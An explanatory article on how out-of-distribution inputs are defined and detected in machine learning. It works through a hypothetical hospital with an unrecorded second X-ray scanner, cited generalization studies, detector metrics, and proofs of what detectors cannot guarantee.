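# Defining out-of-distribution inputs when the variables that define them are unknown

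## Unfamiliar inputs and how the variable that sets them apart can stay unknown

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from the data used to train a machine-learning model. People have to specify how it differs, and they do so in competing ways. Developers train a model by fitting it to a large collection of examples, such as X-rays labelled with a doctor's diagnosis, and then use it on new cases. This usually works, but it can fail when the new cases come from another camera, another group of people or another year. The model may then give wrong answers with the same apparent confidence as right ones. Developers could collect data on the difference that matters if they knew beforehand what it was, but often nobody knows.

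### What a measured accuracy covers

Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution $P(x, y)$, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input $x$ and a right answer $y$. An input from that same distribution is in-distribution (ID). To test the model, developers hold back some of the examples during training and count the model's mistakes on them afterwards. As the held-back sample grows, its error rate approaches the error rate over the whole of $P$. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that this method assumes the training data and the later data share one distribution. If they don't, even a large held-back sample may not show how often the model will be wrong on the later data.

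Suppose the model $f$ meets a different distribution $Q$ after release. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes its average error there as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f),$$

where $R_P(f)$ is the average error under the training distribution and $\Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$ is the price of the change. More held-back data will pin down $R_P(f)$ ever more precisely and give no information at all about $\Delta$. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes what the user gets as an "extremely brittle implicit contract". Good performance necessarily follows only if the two distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true.

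Large, careful tests do not solve this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The evaluators then found a distribution shift when they ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, and its decision threshold needed recalibration.

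### Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift

A distribution $P(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and right answers $y$ can change in several ways, and looking at its marginal and conditional distributions helps distinguish them. $P(x)$ describes which inputs arrive, $P(y)$ how common each right answer is, $P(y \mid x)$ which answer is right for a given input, and $P(x \mid y)$ what the inputs with a given answer look like.

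| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, $P(x)$ | The right answer for any given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | A new scanner makes darker images of the same diseases |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, $P(y)$ | The look of each class, $P(x \mid y)$ | In winter more patients have pneumonia, which looks as it did in summer |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Possibly the inputs | Doctors adopt stricter criteria, and an image that counted as pneumonia last year now counts as normal |
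| Semantic shift | The classes that turn up | The model's own list of answers | A model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" receives a photograph of an airplane |

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists patient demographics, acquisition hardware and diagnostic criteria among the factors whose change can degrade a medical model over time, so one product in one hospital can face label, covariate and concept shift. The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which observes that a model given such an input cannot label it correctly.

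Researchers use different names for these kinds of shift. Tamang and colleagues put new classes and changed answers under one heading, while Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden nuisance factor or instruction. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the detection of new classes as the mainstream of the field, but a new scanner can change the inputs without adding a class.

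Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so a good enough model could still answer everything correctly. But the inputs alone can't confirm that a shift is of this kind. Checking whether $P(y \mid x)$ has changed requires correct answers, and after release there are usually few or none. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the assumption that $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged very strong and untestable, and warns that it could lead to silent failures.

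Some distribution shifts are harmful, meaning that they lower the model's performance, and others are benign. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that no general rule relates the size of an unspecified distributional difference to the risk of catastrophe.

### A second scanner that nobody records

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the developers trained it on images from one scanner. The hospital then adds a second scanner, which produces 50 of the 1,000 images the model receives each day. Nobody records which scanner took which image. The defining variable, meaning the property whose value makes an input OOD, is the make of the scanner. The correct diagnosis for any given image has not changed, so this is covariate shift.

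A drop in accuracy on the new scanner's images would be easy to miss. If 5% of the images came from the new scanner, and the model were right on 60% of those and 90% of the old scanner's, its overall accuracy would fall only from 90% to 88.5%, even though the error rate for patients scanned on the new machine would have quadrupled from 10% to 40%.

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) ran a real experiment similar to this one in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*. They trained a network to tell lungs with COVID-19 from healthy lungs on 300 images from a Fujifilm scanner at one Spanish hospital, then tested it on sets of 94 images from elsewhere. They measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which for a diagnostic model is the chance that it ranks a random sick patient's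 image above a random healthy patient's. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

At a second hospital with the same model of scanner, the AUROC fell by 0.098. It was 0.189 below the starting point on images from that hospital's Carestream scanner and 0.335 below on images from its General Electric scanner, where the network did about as well as chance. The General Electric machine has a linear response function (the rule that turns the detector's signal into brightness), whereas the other two have a logarithmic one. The network was trained on only 300 images, and a larger and more varied set might well have reduced the drop. Still, a difference in response function, which few doctors would think to ask about, was enough to make the model useless.

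### Recorded, visible or absent

A variable that defines out-of-distribution inputs can stay unknown in three ways. It may be recorded, but nobody suspects its role. It may be visible in the input, but nobody has named or recorded it. Or it may be absent from the input.

Hospitals record many variables that nobody suspects of setting inputs apart. Every medical image file, for example, has a header with technical details of the machine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) examined headers from 498 British mammography systems and found a range of software versions, processing settings and dose levels, but did not measure whether any of these affect AI software. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) measured the effect of one header entry, the manufacturer, on three AI systems. Setting the alarm threshold on General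 Electric images and then applying it to Philips images raised the rate of false alarms by 442%, 63% and 436%, although the women screened were similar. A hospital that never broke its results down by manufacturer would see the extra false alarms but not their cause, even though it had the manufacturer on record.

Other variables are visible in the input but not recorded in the dataset. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on shortcuts in medical imaging, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. These tubes show clearly on X-rays, but doctors insert them to treat the condition, so a model that relies on them will do worst on patients who have not yet had treatment.

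Like the drains, the second scanner in the hypothetical hospital affects the pixels even though it isn't recorded in any log. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues found how strong such an effect can be. They had an algorithm group the test images using only the network's features, the numbers by which it represents an image internally. The images fell into three groups, one for each make of scanner, with sick and healthy lungs mixed together in each.

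Examining images cannot reveal a variable that is absent from them. Stricter diagnostic criteria, for example, change which answer is right without changing any pixels. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts it, familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues list labelling criteria, demographics, workflow and the local pattern of disease among the factors that do not change pixel values. They attribute the drop of 0.098 between two hospitals with the same scanner to factors of this sort.

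Some of these factors may be present in the input, though, even if people can't see them. *SHORTKIT-ML* also cites work that recovered patients' demographic attributes from a network's internal representation of their images.

### Why the training data can hide it

Developers test their models, but they may still miss a variable as important as the make of a scanner, for two reasons.

One way a variable can stay unknown is that it never varied in the data. In the invented hospital, every training image and every held-out image came from the same scanner. Because a constant cannot correlate with anything, the developers could search these images for years and find no sign that the scanner mattered.

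A variable can also stay unknown because it always varied together with something else. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both collections reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

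Much of that 0.931 came from recognising hospitals rather than reading lungs. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled data. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Another network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

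Zhao gives the bare form of the problem. Let a core feature determine the right answer $Y$ everywhere, and let a shortcut feature $X_{\text{spur}}$ agree with $Y$ only with some probability that depends on the environment $e$:

$$\mathbb{P}_e(X_{\text{spur}} = Y) = p_e.$$

If $p_e$ is high and is the same in every training environment, the shortcut predicts well and no one can tell from the data that it is unstable. The instability shows only when $p_e$ differs between environments, and someone must already have thought of the shortcut to collect such environments on purpose.

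### Scores, thresholds and two measures of a detector

If nobody can list the variables in advance, a program might still flag inputs that look strange. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), where he described a way to measure how novel an input is and tested it on oil pipeline monitoring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated unfamiliar inputs as a safety problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel made detecting them a standard task with agreed measures in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

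A model's confidence, taken at face value, is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

A detector computes an OOD score for each input, which should be higher the more unusual the input is, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In the hypothetical hospital, the staff could score a stack of images from before the second scanner arrived and set the threshold so that 95% fall below it. Any detector with a threshold set this way will wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 images that the old scanner produces each day.

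A better detector flags more of the 50 images from the second scanner. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal at this threshold. (The name is confusing because the convention counts "normal" as the positive verdict, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts.) With an FPR@95 of 40%, the detector accepts 20 of the 50 images and flags 30. The staff find about 78 flagged images a day, fewer than half of them from the second scanner.

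The AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. One day's images form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs with one image from each scanner, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the second scanner's image has the higher score in 42,750 of them.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high FPR@95, the share of out-of-distribution inputs it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, report a simple detector with an AUROC of 0.953 on one pair of photograph collections. Its FPR@95 was 34.7%.

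Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Even with an FPR@95 of zero, the hospital's detector would flag 50 images from the new scanner and 48 from the old one, so nearly half its alarms would be false.

Computing AUROC or FPR@95 requires knowing which images came from which scanner. Researchers know this because they mix two collections themselves, so a published AUROC measures how well a detector finds a difference that someone had already picked out. The staff of the hypothetical hospital can set their detector's threshold from old images alone, but they cannot compute its AUROC or FPR@95 for a scanner they do not know about.

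## Choosing a definition of out-of-distribution

Before the staff of the hypothetical hospital pick a detector, they have to decide what it should find. The model reads some of the second scanner's images correctly. Those images might deserve a flag because the scanner is new, or they might be inputs that a good model should handle. Researchers haven't settled this either. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined" and describes earlier work aimed at detecting new classes and more recent work aimed at detecting a model's failures.

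Three X-rays are enough to distinguish the rival definitions. Two come from the second scanner, and the model reads one correctly and misreads the other. The third comes from the first scanner, and the model misreads it too.

### A different distribution

On the broadest definition, data are OOD whenever

$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y).$$

*Explanation Shift* (2023) uses a narrower definition, which compares only the distributions of the inputs and applies to a whole new dataset, not to single inputs. This suits a hospital that has last month's images and wants to know whether anything has changed. The staff don't need diagnoses or have to name a variable, but they must decide which images to group together.

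How the staff group the images can change which ones count as OOD. Suppose the second scanner takes 50 of a day's 1,000 images. If the staff group the images by day, all 1,000 count as OOD, including the 950 from the old scanner, because each is a draw from a mixture of the two scanners' images that differs from the training distribution. If they group the images by scanner, only the 50 count as OOD. But grouping by scanner requires a log of which scanner took each image, and nobody kept one.

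Classifying an input as out-of-distribution also doesn't identify what changed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, the change may be in the starting state, the observations, the way the environment responds, the reward, or several of these at once (*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

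Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They argue that researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, so people might believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases. The inequality holds both when every X-ray gets one per cent darker and when photographs of airplanes replace the X-rays, but a method that works on the darker images may not work on the airplanes.

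Farquhar and Gal replace it with four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Developers of the hospital's model could make a test set for each type. They could darken the old scanner's images by computer (transformed), use X-rays from another hospital (related), collect pictures of anything except chests (complement) or generate random noise (synthetic). Good results on one of these test sets would be weak evidence of how the model would do on the other three.

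They also provide a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they considered. For the hospital, the developers might state that they tested artificial changes in brightness on adult patients at one site, and did not test scanners from other manufacturers or images of children. This would stop readers from expecting too much. But the statement can list only variables that someone has thought of, and these would probably not include the scanner's response function.

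### Improbable, or outside the support

Under one definition for single inputs, an input $x$ is OOD if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs the distribution can produce. In a softer version, $x$ is OOD if its probability density $p(x)$ is below some small number $\epsilon$.

Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those outside the training support works best when the inputs are a few measured quantities with known limits. *Positional Attention* (2024), which studies how networks learn to compute with lists of numbers, bounds the share of test lists that fall inside the training support when the test numbers come from a wider range. For lists of two numbers and a range scaled up by a factor of 2, the share is at most 43.75%. For lists of eight numbers and a factor of 10, it is at most 0.34%. So a test set can come from a different distribution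 while a large part of it still lies within the training support.

Nobody knows where the support of an image distribution ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, cite a finding that new images, including ordinary held-out test images, almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training examples. They conclude that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution.

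Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those with low density also has a problem, because an input can have a higher density than every training example and still look like none of them. For example, if 1,000 independent quantities each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet almost every sample lies about 32 units from that point.

An unfamiliar input can also fall in the middle of the data. Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, imagines a researcher who collects men's heights only in Bolivia, where the average is 163.0 cm, and the Netherlands, where it is 183.8 cm. With equal samples, the overall average is about 173 cm. A detector that measures distance from this average will rate a man of 173 cm as the most normal, although the sample has fewer men near that height than near either country's average. Lazebnik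 calls an unfamiliar value "inside" OOD if it has training values on both sides, and "outside" OOD if it lies beyond all of them. In his artificial datasets, outside values raised a model's error more than inside ones.

### Familiar values in a new combination

Suppose the developers had trained on adults from both scanners but on children from the first scanner only. The training data would then include children and images from the second scanner, but no images of children from the second scanner. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, defines this case precisely. A combination $(f_1, \dots, f_m)$, with one value for each variable, is compositionally out-of-distribution if no training example has the whole combination but, for every $j$, some training example has $f_j$ as its $j$th value.

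Checking variables one at a time can miss combinations of values that are absent from the training data. *Synbols* (2020), which presents a tool for generating images of symbols, builds hard tests from such combinations. It leaves large holes in the joint distribution of two variables, such as size and rotation, while keeping the distribution of each variable comparable between training and test images. Lazebnik's inside and outside labels would miss these holes because they apply to one dimension at a time.

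Developers also cannot cover every combination. Twenty yes-or-no properties have 1,048,576 combinations, more than six times the number of X-rays that Zech and colleagues gathered. Any X-ray is a new combination if described in enough detail, so calling a combination new means little until someone has chosen which variables to combine. The same choice arises for language models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) separates new combinations of familiar operations from partly new and wholly new ones.

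### A new class

For most machine-learning tasks, the survey by Yang and colleagues defines "distribution" as the distribution of labels and writes the OOD condition as $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$. The formula alone is too loose, since it also holds in a winter when pneumonia is merely more common than in the training data. The survey narrows the definition by also requiring that OOD inputs share no labels with the training data.

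Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those that belong to a new class is the clearest option when the list of classes is fixed and someone can say what each input shows. But whether an input counts as out-of-distribution then depends on how the developers wrote the list. The hospital's model answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". No input belongs to a new class for this model, because "no pneumonia" is the right answer for a lung with a tumour and, strictly, for a photograph of an airplane.

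Researchers also disagree about whether unfamiliar members of familiar classes are OOD. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, counts a dog as OOD if its breed is missing from the training set. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) instead expects the model to classify inputs from new domains correctly as long as their classes are known. On that view, the model should classify the second scanner's images correctly too.

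### Missing what matters for the task

Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, start from what the developers intend the model to handle. Their example is a classifier that tells sitting birds from flying ones. It may have learned from birds on trees and birds in the sky, but its users will expect it to recognise a bird sitting on snow. Kaur and colleagues therefore introduce an intended distribution $\mathcal{D}_I$, which is broader than the training distribution, and define the intended inputs as

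$$\mathcal{X}_I = \{x : \mathcal{D}_I(x) > \epsilon\}.$$

An input is OOD if the part of it that matters for the task has low probability under $\mathcal{D}_I$. The bird on snow is in-distribution. A tree without a bird is OOD, and so is a photograph too blurry or dark for a person to label.

Applying this requires separating the relevant part of an image from the rest. Kaur and colleagues suggest using either expert guidance or a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class or to the background, to pick out the relevant pixels for scoring. They tested their segmentation method on pictures of water or land without birds, for a model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its detection rate was 98.97%, compared with 22.75% to 41.75% for five older detectors. On pictures of bald men, for a model that judged whether hair was grey, its rate was 74.36%, compared with 28.72% for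 the best older detector. The older detectors did badly when the background or the person's sex was familiar from training.

These are strong results, but in both tests a person could easily say that the bird or the hair was what mattered. Kaur and colleagues also prove that their estimate of the intended distribution gets close to the true one as the training set grows, provided that the relevant parts of the training images already resemble those of the intended images. In the Spanish experiment by Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues, the General Electric scanner's response function altered the brightness of the lungs themselves, so cutting away everything else would not have removed the difference.

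### An input the model gets wrong

Guérin and colleagues would drop similarity to the training data as the thing to detect. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside this set and accepts everything inside it. They call such inputs "out-of-model-scope".

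They argue for this partly by showing how arbitrary the alternative can be. They brightened photographs by increasing factors and tested a network that was right on 93.7% of the originals. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is clear whether the network got each photograph right, but not at which factor the photographs become OOD.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image, for 27 OOD datasets and two types of network. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the images had shifted in other ways or when someone had altered them to fool the network.

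The 7% figure depends on how many OOD images the experimenters mix in, and in a hospital it could be far worse. With the accuracies assumed earlier, the model misreads 20 of the second scanner's 50 daily images and 95 of the first scanner's 950. A detector that perfectly identified the second scanner's images would flag all 50, stopping 20 of the 115 errors (about 17%) but also holding back 30 correct readings.

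### An input the model cannot or should not handle

Yang and colleagues also define an input as OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it, which makes the definition partly a policy choice. For ordinary image classification, they expect a model to cope with covariate shift, so only new classes count as OOD. For high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, they say the model should be very conservative and reject any input that deviates from the training distribution, so the condition becomes $P(X) \neq P'(X)$.

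Where a regulator or a hospital has decided what the model is for, it is natural to define OOD inputs as those outside that use. If the approval covers one make of scanner, an image from another make is OOD even if the model performs well on it. Staff can apply this rule without labels, but they need a record of which scanner took the image.

### Three X-rays, seven sets of verdicts

Suppose the second scanner's images are darker than any in the training set, all three X-rays show the lungs clearly, and the X-ray from the first scanner looks ordinary.

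| OOD means | Second scanner, read correctly | Second scanner, read wrongly | First scanner, read wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a different distribution, grouping by scanner | OOD | OOD | ID |
| From a different distribution, grouping by day | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Outside the training support | OOD | OOD | ID |
| Belongs to a new class | ID | ID | ID |
| Lacks what matters for the task | ID | ID | ID |
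| The model gets it wrong | ID | OOD | OOD |
| Outside the approved use (first make of scanner only) | OOD | OOD | ID |

Only defining out-of-distribution inputs by model error separates the two harmful readings from the harmless one. Grouping by day also flags the misread image from the first scanner, but it flags all the other images from that day too.

Definitions that agree here can disagree in other cases. If the hospital had bought a second machine that produced identical images but wasn't covered by the approval, those images would be within the training support but outside the approved use.

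### Error or meaning

Under the definition by model error, an input is out of scope if the model gets it wrong. This is attractive when the defining variable is unknown, because nobody has to name the scanner, suspect the response function or decide whether a chest drain is part of the background. Guérin and colleagues add that researchers can easily measure a monitor's performance by this standard, since their test sets already include the correct answers.

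The hospital doesn't have those answers when an image arrives, which is why it needs the model. So the staff can use the definition to grade a detector afterwards, on images that doctors have read, but not to sort new images as they arrive. Whether an image is in scope also depends on the model. Guérin and colleagues say that another network will probably have a different scope, so a software update could move an X-ray in or out of scope even if nothing else in the hospital changed.

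Lucky guesses are a further problem. A network that guesses between two equally common answers is right half the time, so half of the images it reads would count as within its scope, though few doctors would want to rely on those readings. Guérin and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user has fixed. But the result then depends again on how the images are grouped. With a threshold of 85%, the second scanner's images are OOD when taken alone (60% accuracy) but not when grouped with the rest of the day's images (88.5% accuracy).

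A definition by meaning is more stable. Two hospitals with different models could agree that an X-ray must show both lungs clearly, and a software update wouldn't change whether a given image met that definition. The drawback is that someone has to choose the attributes, and everything else is then treated as irrelevant, including variables that nobody has thought of. It is reasonable to require that the bird classifier be unaffected by those other variables, but the definition doesn't show that it is. The Spanish network failed on many of its images even though they showed lungs, the attribute that mattered.

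Defining out-of-distribution inputs by the model's errors therefore seems better for measuring whether a detector protects anyone, while defining them by meaning seems better for stating what the model should handle. Safety engineers already distinguish between the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates the domain where a system should operate from the model's approximation of that domain, and marks regions inside the approximation where the model still errs. Its example is a traffic sign that a model failed to learn even though the developers had raised its overall training score as high as they could.

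A detector may not identify the inputs that fit the chosen definition. Li and colleagues argue that many popular detectors, which rely on a classifier's uncertainty or features, measure something other than whether an input is OOD, and every detector needs assumptions about the inputs it is meant to detect.

### Choosing by what a flag will trigger

The staff can mostly settle which definition to use by writing down what action will follow when an input is flagged. They should then pick the definition under which that action would be right for every flagged input.

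If a flag withholds the model's answer and sends the X-ray to a radiologist, the definition should cover the images the model gets wrong. The staff can have doctors read a sample of flagged and unflagged images, then count the errors the flag caught and the correct answers it withheld. If a flag makes a technician retake the image, Kaur and colleagues' definition fits, because the flag should depend on whether the image shows the lungs clearly. If a flag leads developers to add an answer to the model's list, it should mean that the image belongs to a new class. If a flag blocks an unapproved use, the definition should follow the terms of the approval.

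If engineers respond to the flag by looking for a cause or resetting a threshold, the definition need only require a difference between distributions, and it should apply to batches. This definition is also the most useful when nobody has named the variable, because engineers can start looking before anyone knows whether the model has done worse. A hospital that wants both a second reading and an investigation needs a separate flag and definition for each.

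A detector on a moving machine also has to raise its flag in time. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it, then changed the task in five ways, for instance by making the box heavier or replacing it with a sphere. They compared three detectors, and all three did well at detecting the changes, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90. But some changes did little harm. When the box started near the edge of the table, the arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts.

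Haider and colleagues then checked whether each alarm came early enough for stopping the arm to prevent a dangerous drop. On average, the detectors raised the alarm in time for only 52% to 65% of the preventable drops, with false-alarm rates of 81% to 85%. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue for judging the competence of the whole robot, and the robot arm results support this. When the box was moving, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 drops, however early the alarm came. Preventing the other 41 would have required a better response than stopping, whichever definition the engineers had chosen.

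## What no detector can do without assumptions

Whichever definition the hypothetical hospital chooses, no detector is guaranteed to flag X-rays from every changed source, whatever the change. Researchers have proved this in several ways, and the proofs are useful in practice because they show which assumptions would make detection possible.

### One X-ray as a hypothesis test

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat detection on a single input $x$ as a statistical test between two hypotheses:

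$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_A: x \sim Q \ \text{ for some } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the training inputs, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a collection of other distributions that might have produced $x$. The test statistic, $\phi(x)$, is the detector's OOD score. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs from $P$ that the test flags, and the power is the share it flags from a given $Q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$. A test that flagged inputs at random would have power equal to its false-alarm rate and an AUROC of 0.5.

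Their Proposition 1 states that for any test statistic $\phi$ there are distributions $Q$, different from $P$, for which the power equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. If the hospital's detector flags 5% of the first scanner's images, there is another possible source of images of which it would also flag exactly 5%. The proposition requires only that $\phi$ often gives the same value to different inputs. A score that reduces a million pixels to one number of limited precision will meet this condition.

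More training data would not remove this limit. Zhang and colleagues allow the test statistic to use the exact training distribution, so the limit applies even to a detector with perfect knowledge of the first scanner.

### A die that always shows six

For example, each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so the log-probability of any roll is $\log(1/6) \approx -1.79$. Suppose a detector flags rolls whose log-probability is low, and someone swaps the fair die for one that always shows six. The detector still computes $-1.79$ for every roll, because it uses the fair die's probabilities. Any threshold will therefore flag all the rolls of both dice or none of them.

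More rolls don't help this detector. Every sequence of ten rolls has the same log-probability under the fair die, about $-17.9$, including ten sixes in a row. A gambler would notice the swap quickly, but only by using another statistic, such as the number of sixes.

The general proof works the same way. We group all inputs by their value of $\phi$ and, within a group, pick two separate sets, each with positive probability. We then move some probability from one set to the other, keeping the group's total the same. In the new distribution, each value of $\phi$ is exactly as common as before, so no threshold on $\phi$ can reveal the change. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument by moving the probability in two different ways, which gives two new distributions that the score can distinguish neither from $P$ nor from each other.

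The same thing can happen with continuous measurements. Suppose the brightness and contrast of the hospital's training images, once standardised, follow independent standard normal distributions. On a new scanner, bright images always have high contrast and dark images always have low contrast. Zhang and colleagues construct a version of this case that doesn't involve X-rays. They draw points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. Every point stays at the same distance from the centre, so its density under $P$ does not change. A detector based on density would do no better than chance, even though half of the possible combinations of brightness and contrast no longer occur.

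### Each test misses different distributions

The undetectable distribution in Proposition 1 depends on the test, so the proposition does not imply that some distribution is undetectable by every test. For example, a detector that flags sixes would flag every roll of a die that always shows six, but also a sixth of a fair die's rolls. It would do no better than chance on a die that shows six a sixth of the time and one otherwise. A detector that flags ones would easily detect that die.

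If the staff ran several detectors at once, fewer changes would go undetected, but some would still be missed. Many images would still share the same combination of scores, and probability could shift among those images without changing how often each combination occurs.

A simpler argument applies even to a statistic that gives every input its own value. Any usable detector accepts some inputs, so a source that produces only accepted inputs will never set it off.

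These proofs mean that a vendor cannot truthfully guarantee that a detector works on all unknown changes. They don't show that detectors usually fail, because they construct a distribution to defeat a given test, and there is no reason to expect data from a real scanner to match that distribution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which distributions a detector is meant to find before they can call it better than another.

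### Images that either scanner could have produced

Some errors are unavoidable even if the designers know both distributions exactly. According to Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2, if $Q$ can produce inputs within the support of $P$, any test has a non-zero probability of error. A six, for example, could come from either die. The best possible test flags sixes and has an AUROC of 11/12, or about 0.92. Likewise, if the second scanner's images were only slightly darker on average, some of them would look just like images from the first.

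The proposition is slightly too general as stated. All points with $x_1 = x_2$ lie within the support of a two-dimensional normal distribution, but that distribution produces such points with probability zero. Testing whether $x_1 = x_2$ would therefore separate it perfectly from a distribution confined to that line. The proposition does hold when both distributions have positive density over some shared region, which is more realistic for two scanners.

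### Why a low density is not enough

It is natural to assume that an input is OOD if the training distribution rarely produces anything like it. But an input can be rare under the training distribution and even rarer under the alternative. If a share $\alpha$ of the incoming inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular input is one of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}.$$

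$p(x)$ is the density under the training distribution. The ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$ measures the evidence that an input is OOD, and Li and colleagues point out that we generally can't learn anything about this ratio from $p(x)$ alone. A patient with a very rare bone deformity will have an X-ray with a low $p(x)$. If the second scanner is no more likely than the first to receive such a patient, the deformity is no evidence that the second scanner took the image.

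Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. The training inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The OOD density divided by the training density is $e^{2x-2}$.

| Input | Training density $p(x)$ | Ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = -3$ | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.054 | 7.4 |

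A density-based detector will give $-3$ a much higher anomaly score than 2. But if in-distribution and OOD inputs are equally common, $-3$ is about 3,000 times more likely to be in-distribution than OOD, while 2 is about seven times more likely to be OOD than in-distribution.

A worse model of the training data can be a better detector. Suppose the detector now uses the density of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ as its model of the training data. With $\mu = 0$, the model is exact and the AUROC is about 0.855. Li and colleagues show that detection is best as $\mu$ goes to $-\infty$, where the model's fit to the training data gets worse without limit. The detector then ranks larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC is about 0.921.

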